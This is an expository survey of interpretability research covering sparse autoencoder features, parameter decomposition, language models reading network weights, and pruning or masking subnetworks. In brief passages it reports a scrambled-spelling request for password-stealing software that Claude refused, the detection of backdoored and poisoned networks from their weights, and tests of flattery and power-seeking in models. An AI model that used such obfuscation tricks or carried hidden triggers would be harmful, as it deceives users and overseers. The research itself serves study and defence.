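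In attribution graphs, the part of the activations that the features don't capture appears as *error nodes*, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, and it refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from, although safety researchers would want to understand how a model handles unusual prompts like this one.

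### Features that split

Larger dictionaries also divide up the features of smaller ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven more specific ones in the dictionary of 34 million. The number of features a model has for San Francisco therefore depends on the dictionary size researchers choose.

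Splitting can break up even a simple function. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A specific feature can also take over part of a more general one, leaving, for example, a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Switching off a feature that seems to represent US cities would then miss those two.

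Ameisen and colleagues work around this by manually grouping related features, which is slow and probably loses information. They think the real solution is a hierarchy that keeps general and specific features together. They mention two proposals of this kind: Matryoshka SAEs (named after nested dolls) and meta-SAEs, which try to unify related features after training.

### A different seed gives different features

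In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features between the two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match (1 means the same direction). In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a smaller dictionary and model, the figure was 42%.

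Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. The second SAE had nothing similar, so a single run misses features that make sense to people. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

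*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this look less damaging. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. They compared only decoder directions, a looser standard than Paulo and Belrose's. Removing the unstable features did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

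The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. Features that shared a two-dimensional plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the SAEs found the plane. The other features reappeared almost every time. For knowledge of this kind, the stable unit may be a plane or a larger subspace rather than a single direction.

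Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable. Pooling features from several runs worked better. The team removed near-duplicates and used the most common features to start a new SAE, which was more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This requires training several SAEs, but Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that measurements from a single run predict fairly well which features will recur. The best predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

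Stability also depends heavily on how many features are active at a time. In Lim and colleagues' small model, 64% of features were stable across three seeds with 64 active, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. Most features in the dictionary with 256 active were rarely or never used, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

### Comparisons with simpler baselines

A plausible description alone is poor evidence that an SAE feature reflects something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the features could still get high scores for interpretability. This is probably because a random network still passes along which token it received, so a feature can respond consistently to one word. Few of these features recurred with a new seed, so stability across seeds is a useful second check.

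Chen and colleagues compared SAEs with independent component analysis, a much older statistical method for finding directions in data. Removing SAE features from inside the MLP lowered the probability of the right answer by 73% in the smaller Gemma model and 78% in the larger one. Removing directions found by the older method lowered it by 58% and 52%, so a good part of the effect doesn't require SAEs. Removing random directions lowered it by at most 5%.

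### From features back to weights

A feature describes an activation that exists for one token of one input, so finding the feature does not identify the weights that produced or use that activation. OpenAI lists this among the main limits of its own work. In the residual stream, a feature can combine contributions from every earlier layer. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features with all the neurons in earlier layers, and for 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Transcoders connect features through weights, but these weights belong to the transcoder, and deleting one of them does not change the original model. (The next section compares transcoders with methods that split the model's own matrices.) Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 reply therefore still holds, since a belief about kangaroos persists when no feature for it is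 active.

Chen and colleagues tried to trace features to weights. They taught the Gemma models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers. For each relevant feature inside an MLP, they used the decoder direction to find the neurons most involved, then set selected weights leading out of those neurons to zero. In the smaller model, this blocked 81% of the private answers, and 77% when the questions were reworded. Zeroing all the outgoing weights of knowledge neurons blocked 62%, and 25% when the questions were reworded. After the feature-based edit, the model answered only 60% of unrelated questions correctly, though the neuron method did worse, at 19%. Chen and colleagues call their way of mapping features to weights suboptimal and think a better one will need a new algorithm.

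## Splitting weight matrices into working parts

The most direct way to test whether weights have meaningful parts is to split a trained network's matrices and see whether the pieces work separately. *Parameter decomposition* searches for pieces like the Paris matrix. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), using the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. Neurons in several layers may help to store this fact, but the researchers expect it to correspond to a single direction in the space of all the network's weights. Changing the weights along this direction should change the output on prompts that use the fact, while removing the direction should make no difference on any other prompt.

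### Choosing among infinitely many splits

The matrix that stores both Paris and Rome also splits by columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both pieces are rank-one and they add up correctly. But France, (1, 1), now needs both to produce (4, 2), and Italy needs both too. With the Paris and Rome matrices, each country needs only one. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for the split in which each input needs the fewest components.

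This rule is not enough by itself. To allow for superposition, a decomposition can have more components than the matrix has dimensions, so some of them can be invented. Suppose a matrix returns every input unchanged, and the inputs are always (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.71, 0.71). A natural split has one component for each axis, and the third input needs both. But we could add a component for the diagonal and another that cancels it, so that the components still add up to the original matrix. Every input would then need only one component, although the network has no separate mechanism for the diagonal.

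We can detect the invented component by switching it on for an input that supposedly doesn't need it. For (1, 0), it changes the output from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). In the natural split, the second axis's component adds nothing for this input, so it can be on or off. Researchers therefore require unneeded components to be removable in any combination, not only all at once. Without this rule, a decomposition could have one invented component for every training example, which would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without explaining them.

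### How the method works

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduced the current version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which has three steps.

1. *Split.* Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components, plus a remainder $\Delta$ for whatever they miss.
2. *Predict.* For each token of each input, a second network predicts how much the model needs each component. This importance, $g_c$, runs from 0 to 1.
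3. *Remove.* Multiply each component by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, run the model, and compare its output with the original.

The weights in the third step are

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

where $v_c$ is a component's input direction and $u_c$ its output direction. A component with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on. If its importance is 0, any amount of it should be removable, and the same goes for the remainder. Training adjusts the components and the predictor together to meet four requirements.

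| Requirement | Meaning | What training penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The components add up to the original weights | A large remainder |
| Minimality | Each input needs as few components as possible | High importance values |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Any set that includes the needed components gives the original output | Output errors under random removal and under adversarial removal |
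| Simplicity | Each component does as little as possible | Components that many inputs need |

Mechanistic faithfulness has two penalties, so the loss has five terms:

$$L = \beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta}$$

Nobody can test every combination of removals, so the random term samples some of them. The adversarial term uses gradients to search for the combination that does the most damage. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes merge into one rank-one component, and the frequency term discourages this. If $N$ tokens need a component, the term grows as $N\log_2(1+N)$. It is about 666 for a merged component that 100 tokens need, but 567 in total for two separate components that 50 tokens each need. The importance term is the same in both cases, so the frequency term makes training favour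 splitting them.

VPD has two predecessors. In the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) by Braun and colleagues, every component was as large as the whole network, so 100 components took 100 times the memory. APD also estimated importance from gradients, which are often misleading, and researchers had to choose beforehand how many components an average input would use. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) instead used rank-one components, a learned importance predictor and random removal. SPD uses much less memory, but it splits a mechanism that involves several matrices into several components, which someone has to group afterwards. They tested SPD only on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. VPD mainly adds the adversarial and frequency terms. Its predictor also uses activations from the whole model, whereas SPD gave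 each component its own tiny predictor.

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into up to 38,912 components. Only 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, and on average the model needs about 205 of them, or 2.1%, at each token position.

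The decomposition still works without 98% of its components, which would be impossible if every piece of the weights mattered for every input. The number of components in use also seems to depend on the model rather than the researchers' settings. It stayed at 6,500 to 7,000 (by a somewhat different count) when the researchers set the maximum anywhere from half to four times the original. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they were allowed.

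The significance of the 2.1% figure depends on how well the model runs on those components. The table shows each version's prediction error and how much of its original training the model had completed when it performed equally well. All the decomposed versions leave out the remainder.

| Components switched on | Error | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
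| Needed ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed ones only, depending on the cutoff | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The 82% shows that the components nearly add up to the original weights. It doesn't measure isolation, because nothing has been removed. The last row tests whether the needed components are enough on their own, and the result is mixed. Running on them alone typically makes the right next token 21 to 27% less probable, which is a modest loss for a model missing about 98% of its parts. That is roughly as good as the result Gao and colleagues got by replacing a single layer's activations in GPT-4, although the two models are hardly comparable. Measured in training compute, though, the loss is large, because the last improvements in a model take most of the compute. The model also does better with random amounts of the supposedly unneeded components than with none,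 so together they must contribute something.

The decomposition does worse when the components to remove are chosen adversarially. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combination of unneeded components whose removal most changed the model's predictions, and measured the divergence from the original predictions (0 means no change). The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. By 160 steps, the search had found combinations whose removal ruins the output, even though they include no component marked as fully needed.

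We should expect some of this from superposition. Suppose that each of the roughly 9,800 unneeded components nudges a prediction up or down by a tiny amount. Removing all of them would shift the prediction by about 100 times that amount, because most of the nudges cancel. An adversary who removed only the half that push upwards would shift it by 4,900 times that amount. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue that demanding complete robustness would be too strict, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. An engineer who removes a few components on purpose is unlikely to hit on such a combination, but there is no guarantee that the unneeded components never matter.

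The components also vary between runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report that when two decompositions of this model start from different random numbers, a component's best match in the other run has an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions. These similarities are probably well above chance but too low to treat each component as a fixed part of the model.

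### Components that span attention heads

A single behaviour in a transformer can be spread over several attention heads, although many studies treat the head as a natural unit. A head matches a query from the current position against keys from earlier positions, which determines where it draws information from. In the small model, one head in layer 1 gives most of its attention to the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. But using VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query component and a key component for this behaviour whose weights extend over several heads. When they removed the query component, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query component had no visible effect.

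This is good evidence that the component is necessary and that the head is the wrong unit. It is weaker evidence of isolation, because the model needs these two components at 97% or more of all positions. Another query component is more selective. It responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and usually matters only if "it" or "there" came before. But it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

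The researchers also traced how components work together. *Paper Summary*, published by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, gives the example of the model choosing "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One path carries information about gender from "princess", and another responds to "lost" by making pronouns more likely. The size of such a circuit depends on the test. For a prompt with an open angle bracket, 14 components were enough to predict the closing bracket when the researchers simply removed all the others, but this circuit failed completely under adversarial removal. A circuit selected with adversarial removal, for a slightly shorter prompt, had 162 components.

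### Editing a component by hand

A stricter test of whether a component is a real part is to predict the effect of changing it, then change it. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components in the layer 2 MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. When they replaced one component's output direction with one that promotes the letter "o", the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

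ROME also makes rank-one changes, but it adds a component that the engineer designed. Here, ordinary training had already produced a component that picks out emoticons, and the researchers reused it for another purpose. This counts against the claim that a trained matrix has no usable parts.

Ordinary fine-tuning was still more precise. The team trained a small add-on to the same matrix, called a LoRA, to make the same change with few side effects. It beat the manual edit on text near the emoticons and on text in general when trained on 947 examples, but only on the nearby text when trained on 10. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked emoticons because the model seemed to have only a few components for them, so we can't tell from this result how easy it would be to edit a typical piece of knowledge.

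### Erasing and swapping two abbreviations

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and most of the result is irrelevant to someone interested in one piece of knowledge. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version decomposes only what the model uses for chosen inputs. For those inputs, a small set of rank-one components has to reproduce the model's output. Everything else goes into one large catch-all component per matrix, which stays on when the model processes ordinary text. Training includes both the chosen inputs and ordinary text, because components fitted only to the chosen inputs could have any effect on other text.

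They applied it to a model's completion of two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its token tables, they found 248 relevant components, about five per matrix. Some mattered for only one of the two completions and others for both. Removing those specific to one completion suppressed it, while predictions on other text stayed almost identical (a divergence below 0.01). When the researchers left ordinary text out of the training, the components reproduced the two completions just as well, but removing them made predictions on other text much worse.

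Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the output directions of an "np" component and a "pd" component, with some rescaling. The edited model wrote "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np", even in the middle of realistic code. Its other predictions hardly changed, including those where "np" or "pd" was the likely next token for unrelated reasons. This is stronger evidence than the erasure, because training had not prepared the components for a swap. They tried only two pairs of components, and the swap worked for both.

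These results come close to refuting the within-network argument. An ordinary trained network had stored an item in matrices that it uses for everything else, and the researchers found parts that were necessary and selective for it. The components also seem stable, although the evidence for this comes from the four-layer model. Two runs on the same pair of prompts gave very similar components, and 69 of the 77 components also appeared when the researchers decomposed the prompts one at a time. In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code with separately stored items would seriously undermine their case, and this item seems to be stored that way. They could reply that completing a fixed phrase with "np" is different from holding a belief that has consequences, such as where the Space Needle is. Vigouroux and Sharkey themselves call the "np" item a relatively easy target.

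Broader abilities are harder to separate from the rest of the model. For CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, the method found 1,638 components in the four-layer model, using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. Running on these alone, the model still predicted CSS fairly well (a divergence of about 0.6) but failed at everything else, and tended to predict "the" when given English text. Many of the components are also used for other kinds of text, so removing all of them would have affected more than CSS. To remove only CSS, the researchers had to select the components that rarely matter elsewhere, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

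### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that VPD does badly in deeper models because it learns about an inner matrix mainly from changes in the model's final output. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. ASPD also ties each component to a feature like those of a sparse autoencoder and switches the component on only when that feature is active.

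They applied ASPD to one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. To test whether the components were meaningful, they gave a language model four pieces of text that activated one component and a fifth that belonged to another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model chose correctly 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD, where guessing gives 20%. They also tried removing the components most closely linked to a chosen feature. With ASPD, this concentrated the effect on that feature 6.7 times as much as removing random components did, while VPD did no better than random. The edits were still not very selective, since the change in the chosen feature was only about 5% of the change in the others.

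ASPD does not require its components to add up to the original weights, or unneeded components to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested penalties that encourage these two properties and found mixed or harmful effects. Without these requirements, the components describe what a matrix does with typical activations, which is weaker evidence that the weights themselves can be split into separate parts. ASPD also becomes similar to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues treat as a special case of parameter decomposition. Their version of a transcoder scored 60% on the same Qwen matrix.

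The largest model the researchers have completely decomposed so far is GPT-2 small, whose 72 matrices they split into 442,368 components. Some components matched the steps of a known circuit for working out which person a sentence refers to. Others were less specific than the researchers wanted. For example, they had hoped for a component specific to "John" but found one for any token after a name.

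### Giving the raw numbers to a language model

Another approach is to give a network's weights to a language model and ask what the network does. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights to do this for toy transformers with about 2,000 weights. They first taught the model to calculate a toy transformer's output from its weights. When the model had to simulate a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45% because it had learned a shortcut that ignored the MLP's weights. Accuracy reached 99% on new transformers when the model handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the steps in between.

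They then trained a model to answer questions about harmless defects, such as dead neurons, and tested it on backdoors, which make a network misbehave when a secret trigger appears. Its training included no backdoors, but it distinguished infected networks from clean ones with a score of 0.93 for a standard type and 0.81 for a mixture that included disguised ones (guessing gets 0.5). Kabra and colleagues say that the model detects statistical traces of a backdoor rather than the mechanism. Their comparison supports this, since the score on the mixture fell to 0.73 when training started from the model that had learned to simulate transformers.

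In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of small networks without any special training. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether such models understand the weights or guess from what they remember about well-known datasets. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all roughly 125,000 weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. The model did some real arithmetic. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photos of vehicles and animals, it noticed that the ten outputs fell into two groups and named all ten classes correctly.

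Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which doesn't change how the network recognises an image. Claude found the two groups in their new positions but still named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so it labelled cars and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. It also mistook a very accurate satellite image classifier for one trained on animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Most of these tests were single runs, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. Still, the tests show that when the dataset is famous, naming a class correctly is weak evidence of understanding the weights.

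*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra and Claude each identified the game a network played in 12 out of 12 attempts. Both fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, which shows that they were using them. Most of the information came from the first layer, which is almost a map of the board. For a newly trained network that played Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes but not which action hits a mole. In all 10 attempts, it also picked out a language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never identified the trigger or what the trigger did. *Same Fix, Different Weights* reports that in the MIT experiments, Astra failed all four times to tell from weights alone which of two language models flattered its users, but succeeded on all three pairs once it could inspect their attention.

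The same models did far better on a Breakout network whose weights Astra had written directly instead of training them. This network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, while a trained network of the same design uses nearly all of them. Claude and Astra each translated it back into a Python program without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found a similar divide across 210 tasks. Astra passed 83% of the tests, and nearly all its failures involved learned weights.

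Agents are quickly getting better at reading and repairing trained weights, at least when they can experiment. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gives agents 42 trained networks with deliberately inserted faults to repair by editing the weights. The best model solved 29% of these tasks in September 2026 and 73% in November. Most agents find the fault. They more often fail at the next step, when they undo a correct edit because it doesn't raise the score by itself.

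## Cutting out the part of a network that does one job

A simpler way to look for the part of a network that does one job is to switch off most of the weights and leave the rest unchanged. If the few that remain can still add numbers, they form a subnetwork for addition, which an engineer might hope to study, delete or install elsewhere. Braun and colleagues trace the approach back to 1988, when Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky scored the units of a network and removed the irrelevant ones.

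This approach divides a network into whole weights, neurons or attention heads rather than rank-one components. This is a limitation because no mask over weights could remove Paris from the earlier four-weight matrix and keep Rome. Braun and colleagues point out that masking favours parts that line up with single weights or neurons, although gradient descent doesn't necessarily favour them.

### Learning a mask or ranking the parts

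A mask $m$ is a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to switch off. To learn one, researchers freeze the weights $W$ and look for the mask that minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(W \odot m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own entry in the mask. The first term is the error on the chosen task, and the second penalises large subnetworks. Gradient descent can't adjust a number that jumps between 0 and 1, so each weight gets an adjustable probability of being kept. Each training step draws random masks from these probabilities, and backpropagation treats the draws as if they varied smoothly. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half.

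Pruning by importance score needs no mask training. The most direct score for a neuron is the change in the loss when the researcher removes it. Measuring this for every neuron takes too long in a large model, so researchers often estimate it from the gradient. For a group $g$ of weights, such as all those going into and out of one neuron, the estimate is

$$\text{score}_g = \left|\sum_{i \in g} w_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right|$$

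They then switch off the groups with the lowest scores until the subnetwork is small enough.

### Keeping a skill and destroying it

A mask trained to keep a skill tests whether the weights it keeps are sufficient, because all the other weights are turned off. To test necessity, researchers reverse the objective and look for the smallest set of weights whose removal destroys the skill. The two searches can select different weights even in a network that has only four.

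Suppose an input of 1 reaches a network's output by two routes. One multiplies it by $a_1$ and then $b_1$, the other by $a_2$ and then $b_2$, and the output is the sum of the results. All four weights are 1, so the output is 2. Any output above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| Weights | With only these on | With only these off |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1, b_1$ | Yes | Yes |
| $a_1, a_2$ | No | No |
| $a_1, b_1, a_2$ | Yes | No |

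The search for a sufficient set would return one complete route, such as $a_1$ and $b_1$, but the network still answers correctly without it. The search for a necessary set would return one weight from each route, and these can't produce the answer on their own. Only a search for a set that is both sufficient and necessary would return three weights. Ranking the weights by whether removing each one changes the answer would fail, because the network still answers correctly when any single weight is removed.

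### Two adders in one network

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used masks to test whether a network that needs the same operation in two places learns it once or twice. They trained small networks to add two pairs of numbers, $a+b$ and $c+d$, a task for which a programmer would write one adder and use it twice. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs, and only the last two digits of each sum were kept.

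The networks learned two sets of weights, one for each pair. A feedforward network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both. But the weights selected by the mask for the first pair scored 100% on that pair and 1% on the other, no better than guessing. Removing those weights lowered accuracy on the first pair to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. A recurrent network, which processes its input in steps, separated the pairs even more cleanly.

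In another experiment, the networks added or multiplied numbers using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the data enter and leave than on whether the operations are alike. They suggested that networks have trouble learning to reuse an adder because the same weights would have to both carry numbers to the adder and do the arithmetic.

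This is fracture, as in the skull network, and removing one adder leaves the other in place. The researchers found a similar problem in networks they trained to translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves. A mask trained without combinations involving "jump" removed almost half of the output-layer weights for that move, although the original network had learned all the combinations. The network had apparently learned separate patterns for the combinations instead of one general rule.

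In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for subnetworks that each carry out one step of a task. In one task, a network had to find the odd one out among four images, where the other three showed one shape inside another and touching it. The network might check "inside" and "touching" separately, or just recognise the combination. For each check, the researchers learned a mask to select a subnetwork, tested that subnetwork alone, and then tested the rest of the network without it.

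Each subnetwork did better on its own check than on the other, and removing it often hurt its own check more than the other. Some checks were easier to isolate, though. In networks that had to compare the number of shapes and whether they touched, the check for touching had a small subnetwork, while counting was more spread out. Lepori and colleagues also searched networks with random weights. For three of the six checks in ResNet50, an image network, the trained and random networks' results did not differ significantly. Pretraining made the subnetworks more distinct in a small language model, but not in the image networks.

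*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes the evidence from these studies as mixed. But the findings are compatible, because a network can separate different operations and still learn the same operation several times.

### Removing a group of facts

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, trained masks to destroy knowledge. They chose small groups of related facts, such as 19 facts about kinds of location, and looked for weights in the upper half of GPT-2's layers whose removal would make the model forget them. Their loss had four parts:

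$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other facts}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{ordinary text}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{size}}$$

The first part pushes the model towards treating every word as an equally likely answer to the chosen facts. The next two penalise changes to its other predictions, and the last keeps the removed set small. The table shows how much each removal raised perplexity in the smallest GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Before any removal, it was 162 on the chosen facts, 73 on other facts and 38 on ordinary text.

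| Removed | Chosen facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% of weights, learned mask | +591 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 1.4% of weights, random | +24 | +15 | +2.2 |
| 4.7% of neurons, learned mask | +716 | +22 | +4.1 |
| 4.7% of neurons, random | +24 | +8 | +8.3 |

The weight masks passed the tests of necessity and selectivity for groups of facts, and they also worked when the facts were reworded. The neuron masks did more damage to other facts, as we would expect if each neuron serves several purposes.

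The results were much less stable. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search with a different random seed, the two sets of weights overlapped by only 3 to 4%. Chance would give just under 1% if the weights were spread evenly. The four-weight network shows how this can happen, because removing any one of four different pairs of weights breaks it equally well. In GPT-2, removing every weight found by any of three searches raised perplexity on the chosen facts by 1,984, compared with 379 for a single search, though it also did more damage elsewhere. Removing only the weights that all three searches found raised perplexity on those facts by just 8.

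Neuron masks were more stable, with an overlap of 34 to 44%. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that handle both images and text. Its masks over single weights differed each time but performed similarly, while masks over neurons and attention heads were more consistent but performed worse. Li and Subramani's circuits showed a similar trade-off between stability and selectivity.

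### The same fact in different kinds of question

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) extended this method to single facts and to models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They asked whether a model uses the same parts to answer "What is the capital of France?" and to choose Paris from a list. For each combination of fact and question format, they learned a mask over neurons and attention heads. The mask had to be necessary and sufficient for that combination, with little effect on other facts in the same format or on the same fact in other formats.

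For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected parts lowered accuracy on the chosen combination of fact and format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. To test whether the selected parts were sufficient, the researchers replaced the country's name with meaningless characters and restored those parts' original activations, which recovered 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy. Like other restoration experiments, this is a weaker test than running the parts alone.

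The search is also biased towards finding separate parts. Removing a neuron that retrieves "Paris" for every format would damage the other formats, so the penalty would push the mask to leave that neuron out. The results therefore show that each format has some parts of its own, but not that the formats share nothing. Evidence from training makes substantial separation more plausible. Elhelo and colleagues followed facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B and checked whether a fact the model could recall in one format appeared in the others once the model could handle those formats. In 48% of 1,031 cases, the fact appeared late or not at all.

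An engineer who deletes a fact from one format may therefore leave it available in another. Letting the model reason in writing before it answers can also recover the fact. For landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, removing the parts for the format being tested lowered accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the parts for another format lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly. This suggests that written reasoning draws on several of the stored versions of a fact.

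### When the mask creates the skill

A mask can also produce a skill that the network never used. Suppose an input reaches the output through four parallel weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the network multiplies by 15. Switching off the 8 leaves a subnetwork that multiplies by 7, and other masks give every other whole-number multiplier from 0 to 15. Finding a subnetwork that multiplies by 7 therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to do so.

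This happens in larger networks too. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) cites studies which found that networks with random, untrained weights contain subnetworks that are good at particular tasks. It also describes systems that store several tasks in one network by giving each task its own mask or set of weights. A mask can hold up to one bit per weight, more than a quarter of what a trained weight holds on average, so it can hold a lot of knowledge that the weights lack.

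Lepori and colleagues' search of random networks is one way to check whether a mask has created a new operation instead of finding an existing one. Csordás and colleagues applied each mask to only half of a network's layers. If the mask had created a new operation, the masked and unmasked halves would probably no longer work together. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, except when they masked the early layers of one very large network. They also trained masks only on parts of the original task, which should make the search less likely to create new operations. The adversarial removal used in parameter decomposition would be a stricter check, and Bushnaq and colleagues think learned masks are very unlikely to pass it.

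Scoring weights by importance is less likely to create a behavior the network didn't already have, because no mask is trained. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored each weight in models of 8 to 14 billion weights by multiplying its size by the average activation it receives on text typical of a personality. Masking out all but the highest-scoring weights changed how the model answered. On a test of power-seeking, Llama-2-13B scored 41% when a prompt described the personality, 56.5% with the best mask and 64% after fine-tuning.

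The personality subnetworks are less separate than their name suggests. The masks for introverts and extroverts differed by only about 1.3%, and some pairs of similar personalities were so entangled that switching between them failed. Most of each subnetwork does general work that the model needs for any personality.

### Narrow models cut from broad ones

A small model meant for one job can keep parts that also serve other skills, as long as it does the job. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether pruning a broad model is a good way to make such a model. They started with small networks trained to determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string was odd or even. Extra inputs specified which positions to check. Each network learned two separate families of these problems, and the researchers then pruned neurons, aiming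 to preserve the network's ability to solve one family and remove its ability to solve the other.

Accuracy on the family of problems the researchers wanted to keep fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training on it often restored the skill. That was too little training to learn the problems from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. But they could often recover some skill on the unwanted family too. How entangled the families were depended heavily on the network's random starting weights.

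They got cleaner results by training on the wanted family with a penalty on each neuron's weights before pruning:

$$R = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} w_i^2}$$

This penalty pushes whole neurons to zero, so the wanted skill moves into fewer neurons. After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons and could no longer recover the unwanted family at any level of pruning. The skill became separable because they had reorganised the network, not because they had found a part that was already separate.

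Michaud and colleagues also cut Llama-3.2-1B down to a model for Python code. Pruning made its predictions worse, but a little more training on Python repaired them. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a new model from scratch or by distillation (imitating a larger model's outputs). But after enough further training, removing random parts worked about as well as removing those with the lowest scores. The method is therefore useful for making a small Python model, but it did not isolate a group of "Python neurons". A better search might separate Python from other abilities more fully, since they used a simple pruning method and did not test what else the smaller models could still do.

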